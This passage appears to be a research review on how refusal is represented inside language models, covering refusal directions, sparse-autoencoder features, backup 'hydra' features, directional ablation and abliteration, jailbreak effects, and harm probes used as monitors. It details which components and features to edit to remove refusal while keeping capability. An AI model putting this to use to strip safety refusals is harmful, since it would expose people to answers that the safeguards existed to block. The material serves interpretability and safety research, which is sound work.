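In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (October 2026), Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues studied which attention and MLP components write the refusal direction into the residual stream. They deleted the direction from the outputs of individual components instead of from the residual stream, then dropped components from the edit one at a time for as long as it still worked.

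In Gemma 2 2B, Qwen3 4B, Phi-4 Mini and Mistral Small 3.2, editing 28% to 48% of the components before the chosen layer kept 88% to 101% of the effect. Attention made the largest individual contributions, and some MLPs in Qwen wrote against the refusal direction. The direction was concentrated in about half of the residual stream's coordinates, and editing only those kept 86% to 99% of the effect.

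The selective edit did much less damage in Phi-4 Mini, lowering MMLU and GSM8K by less than 2 points each, while editing all the earlier parts lowered them by 22 and 28. The difference was small in the other three models, and the selective edit did slightly worse than the full one on GSM8K in Gemma and Mistral. Siu and colleagues used only Llama Guard to judge harmful answers, so the success rates are less certain than they would be with a second judge.

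They also edited only the parts they had not selected. This hardly affected refusal in Gemma and Phi-4 Mini, where the success rates were 1.6% and 3.3%. The rates were higher in Mistral (17.8%) and Qwen (34.6%). The selected parts therefore account for nearly all of the effect in Gemma and Phi-4 Mini, while refusal seems to be more redundant in Mistral and Qwen.

### Many features and hidden backups

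If a few SAE features carried refusal, removing the right one should have a large effect. Luo and colleagues tested this in Gemma 2 9B by removing the top-ranked features one at a time. The feature most specific to refusal was 1.83 standard deviations more active on refused prompts than on answered ones, but removing it raised harmful compliance to 4% at most. Harmful compliance averaged below 0.2% across the features tested, and all the answers stayed coherent.

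Editing larger sets of features worked much better, so refusal in this SAE depends on many features together rather than a single one. About 84% of the features in the medium-sized set were the same across three different splits of the prompts, so the group is fairly stable.

Testing features one at a time can miss important ones if others take over their function. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2025) found evidence of such backup features in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each harmful prompt, the researchers collected features with decoder vectors close to the refusal direction and removed enough of them to make the model comply. They then discarded features that seemed to have little effect on the first word of the answer.

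The researchers were surprised to find that many of the remaining features were inactive on the prompts where they seemed to matter. Zeroing an inactive feature should have no effect, yet when they left these features out of the edit, successes fell from about 600 of 861 prompts to 372 in Llama, and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. They attribute this to inactive features switching on when the active ones are removed, and call them "hydra" features, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

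Suppose that either feature A or feature B can cause refusal, and that A normally keeps B switched off. Removing A activates B, and removing B leaves A active, so the model still refuses in both cases. Only removing both features stops the refusal, so testing them one at a time would wrongly suggest that neither matters. More generally, behaviour suppressed through an SAE can return if the model has another way to produce it.

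The dormant features may be responding to a general disturbance from the edit rather than serving as backups for safety. In Llama, 74% of them became active on chat-format tokens, and nearly all of these did so on the start-of-text marker. A token in this kind of model receives information only from itself and earlier tokens, so the activation at that marker can't depend on the harmful request. The disturbance could still affect refusal because later tokens attend to the marker.

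Some evidence links the dormant features to refusal. When Prakash and colleagues clamped these features to positive values, Gemma generated text calling meditation harmful at lower strengths and refused to discuss it at higher ones. Llama mostly produced disjointed text containing the word "no". Removing the same number of randomly chosen active features caused no successes in Llama and only five in Gemma, so the original edit did more than disturb the models at random.

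Because refusal features are redundant, different sets of them can also appear to be the important ones. Prakash and colleagues used a statistical model of how features interact to find additional features related to their first set. Removing only these additional features produced harmful compliance on 330 of 372 prompts in Llama, but on only 8 prompts in Gemma. So at least in Llama, neither set is the only set of refusal features.

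### What a successful edit proves

If adding a vector makes the model refuse harmless prompts, the vector is sufficient to cause refusal under those conditions. But the added vector may be much larger than anything that occurs on ordinary prompts, and the model may normally refuse through another mechanism. For example, almost any of the 11 directions can cause refusal of prompts unrelated to its own category.

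Deleting a direction or feature tests whether refusal needs it. If refusal disappears while the model still writes sensible answers, refusal must have depended on something the edit removed. This doesn't make the deleted direction unique, since Wollschläger and colleagues found many directions that pass the same test. If refusal persists, the result is harder to interpret, because either the target doesn't matter or a backup has replaced it. Deleting suspected backups at the same time helps distinguish these explanations, but there are too many combinations to test them all.

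The same limits apply to sets of components. Siu and colleagues claim that editing their selected components is enough to reproduce the effect of the full edit, but not that they found the smallest such set. When they broke ties between equally dispensable components at random, the selection changed, though a core of 8 to 12 components remained.

Claims about features also depend on the SAE's dictionary. One SAE might represent the direction (0.6, 0.8) with a single feature, and another might represent it with two features whose decoder vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both reconstruct the activation perfectly, so accurate reconstruction doesn't show whether the model uses one part or two. Prakash and colleagues' first search selected 110 different features across all prompts in Llama and 2,538 in the smaller Gemma model. That difference may reflect the two SAE collections, and how the search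 worked with each, as much as it reflects refusal.

The meaning of individual features is also uncertain. Prakash and colleagues sorted Llama's features into categories of harm by checking which prompts activated them. Three people then categorised a sample of the features using their descriptions and the texts that activated them most. Only 13% of the labels matched. Researchers can show that a group of features affects refusal by editing it, even when nobody can reliably say what each feature represents.

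### How refusal training shapes the direction

The geometry of refusal may also depend on the training examples. In August 2026, Labunets proposed in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* that a single direction can become dominant because so many training refusals begin with the same words. He studied OLMo 2 1B, a small chat model whose developers also released versions from earlier in training.

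When developers train a model to begin its answer with token r, each step tends to push the final activation in this direction:

w_r − Σ_k p_k w_k

Here w_k is the vector that the model uses to score token k as the next token, and p_k is the probability it currently gives that token. If every refusal begins with "I", the first term is the same for all harmful prompts. Training then pushes the activations for these prompts in similar directions.

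Labunets measured this concentration with stable rank, which is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest of them. It is 1 if all the rows of the matrix lie along one line, and higher if they spread evenly over several directions. For the first tokens themselves, it has a simple form:

stable rank = 1 / (share of refusals with the most common first token)

The stable rank is 1 if all refusals begin with the same token, and 4 if they are split evenly among four first tokens. If half of the refusals begin with "I", the stable rank is only 2, however varied the other first tokens are.

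Labunets took the model's activation on each harmful prompt in several datasets and subtracted the mean activation on harmless prompts. For sets of 60 prompts, the stable rank of these differences was only about 1 to 3. He also calculated how a training step on a refusal would change the activations. On average, this change pointed along the refusal direction at the layers he compared, while training on harmful answers or random English words moved activations the opposite way. When he compared the wider range of directions, not just the average, they matched only partly.

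The earlier versions of the model fit this account. The base model rarely refused, and deleting its mean difference had almost no effect. After the first stage of chat training, the model refused nearly all the harmful prompts, and deletion removed some of those refusals. Deletion worked much better after the later stages, although the direction had hardly changed. The stages differ in several ways, so this comparison doesn't show which part of training made refusal easier to remove.

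In a controlled experiment, Labunets trained the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, varying the number of different first tokens in the refusals from 1 to 16. He compared the models at the point where each first refused at least 60% of the questions. Models trained on more varied openings had a higher stable rank and lost less of their refusal when he deleted a single direction.

He found a similar but weaker pattern without retraining the model, by selecting groups of harmful prompts whose refusals in the dataset began in different ways. Those groups may also have differed in subject. The chemistry experiment used the same questions throughout, so its result is better evidence that the way a refusal begins matters.

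The evidence so far comes from one model with a billion parameters. If the result holds for larger models, the success of directional ablation may partly reflect repetitive training data rather than a fixed feature of how language models represent refusal. This would also fit Joad and colleagues' results, since the different kinds of refusal they studied tend to be worded differently. Labunets tested only deleting a single direction, so an attacker might overcome varied openings by deleting several. He notes that this would work only if the extra directions applied across prompts and deleting them left the model almost as capable.

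## Do the edits remove the recognition of harm or only the refusal?

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognize that the request is harmful and then refuse because of it. An edit could interfere with either step. If it removes the recognition, the model treats the harmful request like any other. If it removes only the refusal, the model still recognizes the harm but answers anyway, and a monitor might still be able to detect that recognition in the model's activations.

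The usual comparison between harmful and harmless prompts mixes recognition of harm with refusal, because models usually refuse the harmful prompts and answer the harmless ones. To separate the two, researchers need harmful requests that a model answers and harmless requests that it refuses.

### Harm at one token, refusal at another

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used these exceptions to study Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that the chat format adds to end the user's turn. Both tokens can draw on the entire request through attention, but the closing markers affect refusal. When the researchers left them out, refusals of AdvBench prompts fell from 96% to 59% in Llama 3, with smaller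 drops in the other two models.

At each token, they averaged the activations for harmful prompts that the model refused and for harmless prompts that it answered. They then scored the activation h of each exceptional prompt by which average it resembled more:

s = cos(h, refused harmful mean) − cos(h, answered harmless mean)

A harmful request that the model answers should score above zero if the activations at a given token mainly track harm, and below zero if they mainly track refusal. At the last token of the request, these requests mostly scored above zero, and harmless requests that the model refused mostly scored below zero. At the end of the prompt the pattern reversed, although in Llama 2 only in later layers.

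Zhao and colleagues compute a harmfulness direction by subtracting the model's mean activation on harmless requests from its mean activation on harmful ones, both taken at the end of the request. Nearly the same subtraction at the end of the whole prompt gives the refusal direction. In Llama 2, the two directions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, so the choice of token can matter as much as the choice of prompts.

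### Asking the model whether a request is harmful

Adding either direction can make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction raised the refusal rate to 94% and the refusal direction raised it to 100%, though the harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models. Refusal rates alone don't show whether the two directions work differently.

Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a test in which recognizing harm and refusing lead to opposite answers. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, a vector that makes the request seem harmful should change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while a vector that only promotes refusal should leave it at "No".

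The harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while the refusal direction generally left it at "No". When the researchers subtracted each direction on harmful requests, only the harmfulness direction made the model call the requests harmless.

This is good evidence that the directions do different things, but the researchers didn't apply them to the same tokens. They added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question. They added the refusal direction to every token, including the question and the closing markers, because it had almost no effect when added to the request alone. Some of the difference in the answers may therefore come from where they added the vectors. Still, the refusal direction's weak effect on the request tokens suggests that it does little to change how the model interprets a request.

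### Later tests of the separation

Work from 2026 mostly supports a partial separation between recognizing harm and refusing. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) finds that, in a multilingual model, the change accompanying refusal is nearly at right angles to the harm direction at every layer, with absolute cosine similarities of at most 0.10. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) calls the representations of harm and refusal "partially distinct". In attacks spread over several messages, directions from the request tokens separated harmful from harmless conversations more reliably than directions from the end of the prompt.

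*HARC* (2026) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the harmfulness and refusal directions are closely aligned in the middle layers and separate most clearly in the late ones. Whether an edit can affect one without the other may therefore depend on the layer where it is applied.

The division between the two tokens isn't strict either. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) trained a readout on the last prompt token, where Zhao and colleagues mainly found refusal, to distinguish ten categories of harm. It reached an average AUROC of 0.937. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen example of a category scores higher than a randomly chosen prompt outside it, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. A readout from the first layer reached 0.903, which suggests much of this information comes from the topic or wording of the request.

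Harm directions in general can reflect the wording of prompts as well as their harmfulness. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) found that final punctuation almost perfectly separated AdvBench's harmful prompts from Alpaca's harmless ones, so he removed it. Zhao and colleagues used prompts from both collections and measured harmfulness at the last token of the request. Punctuation could have contributed to their direction if they did not control for it, but it would not readily explain why adding the direction changed the models' answers about harm.

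### Features that lead to refusal

Sparse-autoencoder features offer another way to separate the stages. In *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, Lee, Breck and Arditi looked for early features in Gemma 2 2B that raise the refusal direction later in the model. They defined R as the size of the activation's component along the refusal direction at the end of the prompt, and calculated its gradient ∇R with respect to the activations at an earlier layer. Each feature's decoder vector d_i then gets a score:

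score of feature i = d_i · ∇R

A high score means adding the feature should increase R. For a prompt about hugging someone, the top features concerned sexual content and domination, while features for greetings and friendly gestures had negative scores. For a prompt about getting a client to pay, features for scams scored high. For a question about a laboratory experiment with bacteria, adding a feature for infectious disease made the model refuse and warn about creating a dangerous pathogen. The refusals matched the added features, so the features seem to change what the model treats as the subject of the request.

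This short study used three hand-written prompts, all of which the model normally answered. One of the researchers called the prompts "very cherry-picked" and expected the features to be less interpretable for requests further from the border between answering and refusing. The experiments also show that harm-related features cause refusal, but not that removing them would stop it.

*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* tests what the edits remove. Yeo and colleagues applied their combined search to seven categories of harm from CatQA, a set of harmful questions sorted by subject. Seven features in Gemma 2 2B and ten in Llama 3.1 8B appeared in the results for every category. The researchers interpreted these shared features as refusal features, and the remaining, category-specific ones as features for harmful concepts.

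Suppressing the common features removed refusal much more effectively than suppressing the category-specific ones, even when those matched the category of the test prompts. But the researchers held each group at its original values while changing the other. If category-specific features cause refusal mainly by activating the common ones, holding the common ones fixed blocks most of their effect, so they will look weak even if they are important. The test therefore shows that the common features affect refusal more directly, but not that they matter more overall.

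Yeo and colleagues then suppressed the category-specific features and measured how much the activation of the common features fell on the closing chat markers, where the common features are most active. As a control, they suppressed random sets of features 100 times as large. The table also shows the drop in the probability of "I", a common first word of a refusal.

| Measure | Features suppressed | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
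|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in common features | Category-specific | 48% | 51% |
| Fall in common features | Random | 5% | 19% |
| Fall in probability of "I" | Category-specific | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Fall in probability of "I" | Random | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The category-specific features clearly help to activate the common ones. The common features fell by about half in both models, but the probability of "I" fell almost twice as much in Gemma as in Llama. In the earlier test, which held the common features fixed, suppressing the category-specific features also removed more refusal in Gemma and had little effect in Llama. Gemma's category-specific features therefore seem to also contribute to refusal without acting through the common ones.

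Jailbreaks affected the models differently too. Yeo and colleagues compared prompts that disguised a harmful request with plainly harmful versions that the models refused. In successful jailbreaks, the common features were 73% weaker in Gemma and 40% weaker in Llama. The category-specific features were 49% weaker in Gemma but only 10% weaker in Llama. The disguise therefore left most of the apparent harm signal intact in Llama, but not in Gemma.

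The effect also depends on the kind of jailbreak. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, adversarial suffixes and role-play templates generally lowered the refusal score but in some cases left the harmfulness score high. Persuasive rewordings sometimes made the harmfulness score negative, which may mean the model no longer represented the request as harmful.

### Do "harm" and "refusal" features deserve their names?

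The researchers' method doesn't fully justify labeling the common features as refusal features and the category-specific ones as harm features. A feature that responded to any kind of harm would appear in all seven categories and count as a refusal feature. A feature that appeared in only six would count as category-specific, and therefore as a harm feature. The search also started from features similar to the refusal direction, so it may have missed harm features that point in other directions.

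Some independent evidence supports the names. The common features are most active at the end of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues also found refusal, and the features' descriptions include compliance and approval. But descriptions are weak evidence, because Prakash and colleagues' three annotators seldom agreed when they categorised such features.

The CatQA dataset's categories of harm may not match the model's own divisions, since Qwen2 apparently treats some of them as closely related and others as quite distinct. Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction for each category, then subtracted these directions while Qwen2 judged requests about hate, harassment and violence. Subtracting either that category's own direction or the one for adult content made the model call every request harmless. With the direction for political campaigning, it called only 32% of them harmless.

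Suppressing one set of features weakened another set and made the usual opening of a refusal less likely. This supports a sequence of at least two steps inside the model, even if the labels "harm" and "refusal" describe those steps only roughly.

### Can one still read harm after refusal is gone?

In the most direct test, Llorente-Saguer compared base, chat and abliterated versions of small models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families. For each model, he used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts to find a direction that separates the two, then tested it on other prompts, including some from collections he had not used to find it. The average AUROC was 0.982, and each abliterated model's score was within 0.003 of its chat version's.

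Removing refusal from the weights therefore left harmful prompts just as easy to detect. Base models gave similar results, in line with Arditi and colleagues' earlier finding. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) reports that MLPs contribute more strongly and more selectively to refusal in chat models than in base models.

However, a probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) may find a harm signal in the edited model even if the model doesn't recognize harm. The model still processes the same words, and the probe may be detecting those words or their topic. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) concludes that harm probes only partly detect something beyond a prompt's wording. On one set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful.

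The edited model's own judgements are better evidence. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, deleted the refusal direction in OLMo 3 7B. Refusals fell from 25% to zero, but the model's score for moral judgement changed by only 0.02, and a probe still identified moral content perfectly. This makes it unlikely that the edit worked by destroying the model's general ability to tell right from wrong. However, the model refused few of the prompts to begin with, and moral judgement isn't the same as recognising a harmful request.

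Cruder edits can damage recognition of harm. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) finds largely separate sets of weights for the abilities it tests, which include detecting harm and explaining it. But after aggressive removal of refusal-related weights, Qwen2.5 14B sometimes gave wrong reasons why a request was harmful, such as its cost or a spelling mistake. That edit deleted weights instead of a direction, so the result doesn't show that directional ablation causes such damage.

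Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to comply with up to 400 harmful requests. The models began to answer new harmful requests, but the harmfulness score at the end of those requests hardly changed. The researchers used this score as a detector called Latent Guard. Among persuasive jailbreaks that worked on Qwen2, it caught 75%, compared with 18% for Llama Guard 3, but it did worse on jailbreak templates.

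Latent Guard worked poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, the Qwen2 version detected only 20% to 51% of unsafe texts, depending on the category. Adding a small number of examples from the same dataset raised this to 83% to 95%. A harm signal that survives the edits can therefore be useful for monitoring, but the monitor needs examples similar to the text it will check. The monitor also can't protect an open-weight model from its own user, who can run the model without it.

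### What the probe on refusal features detects

Yeo and colleagues trained another kind of detector, whose results are easy to misread as evidence about harm. Using plainly harmful and harmless prompts, they trained one probe on the common features alone and another on full activations. They tested both probes on plainly harmful prompts and on disguised harmful prompts that had jailbroken the model.

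For the disguised prompts, the researchers counted "harmless" as the correct label because they were testing whether the probe tracked the loss of refusal. The table gives the percentage of correct labels.

| Model | Probe | Plainly harmful | Successful jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Common features | 88 | 85 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Full activations | 85 | 52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Common features | 83 | 66 |
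| Llama 3.1 8B | Full activations | 97 | 3 |

The probe on common features mostly tracked whether the model would refuse. As a detector of harm, it would have missed 85% of the successful jailbreaks in Gemma. This supports the researchers' view that these features relate more to refusal than to harm.

The experiment is good evidence about the common features but weak evidence about whether the model still recognizes harm during a jailbreak. Llama's full-activation probe labelled 97% of the jailbreaks harmful, which could mean that the harm signal was still there. However, both groups of test prompts were harmful, so a probe that labelled everything harmful would get nearly the same result. Llama's control probe, presumably trained on random features, labelled almost every prompt harmful.

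### Which stage each edit reaches

Directional ablation probably acts mainly on the step from recognizing harm to refusing, because researchers usually take the ablated direction from near the end of the prompt. Ablation edits every token, but it removes little of a harm signal that lies in a different direction. If the refusal and harmfulness directions have a cosine similarity of 0.1, as in Llama 2, ablation removes 1% of the harmfulness direction's squared length. Llorente-Saguer found an angle of about 73° between directions taken from the end of the prompt and from its content as a whole. At that angle, ablation would remove about 9%. The loss could be larger in middle layers where the directions align.

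Contrastive activation addition should act even more specifically on refusal, because both examples in each pair contain the same request. A control vector computed from harmful and harmless instructions may change recognition, refusal or both, depending on where researchers record the activations and apply the vector. No one seems to have measured how well a model edited with either method still detects harm.

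With sparse-autoencoder features, researchers can choose roughly which stage to edit, the recognition of harm or the refusal. Suppressing features common to many categories of harm mainly blocks refusal, while suppressing category-specific features removes some of what triggers it. Luo and colleagues select features using harmful prompts that were refused and harmful prompts that were answered, which should favour features for refusal over those for recognition.

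Even an edit aimed at refusal may change only how the model words its refusals. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) removed a set of features in Gemma 2 9B that affect how the model refuses questions about itself. The model then apologised less but still didn't answer in most cases. The refusal rate measured by a phrase-based classifier fell from 100% to 35%, but a language-model judge found that formal refusals fell only from 65% to 40%, while evasive answers rose from 35% to 50%.
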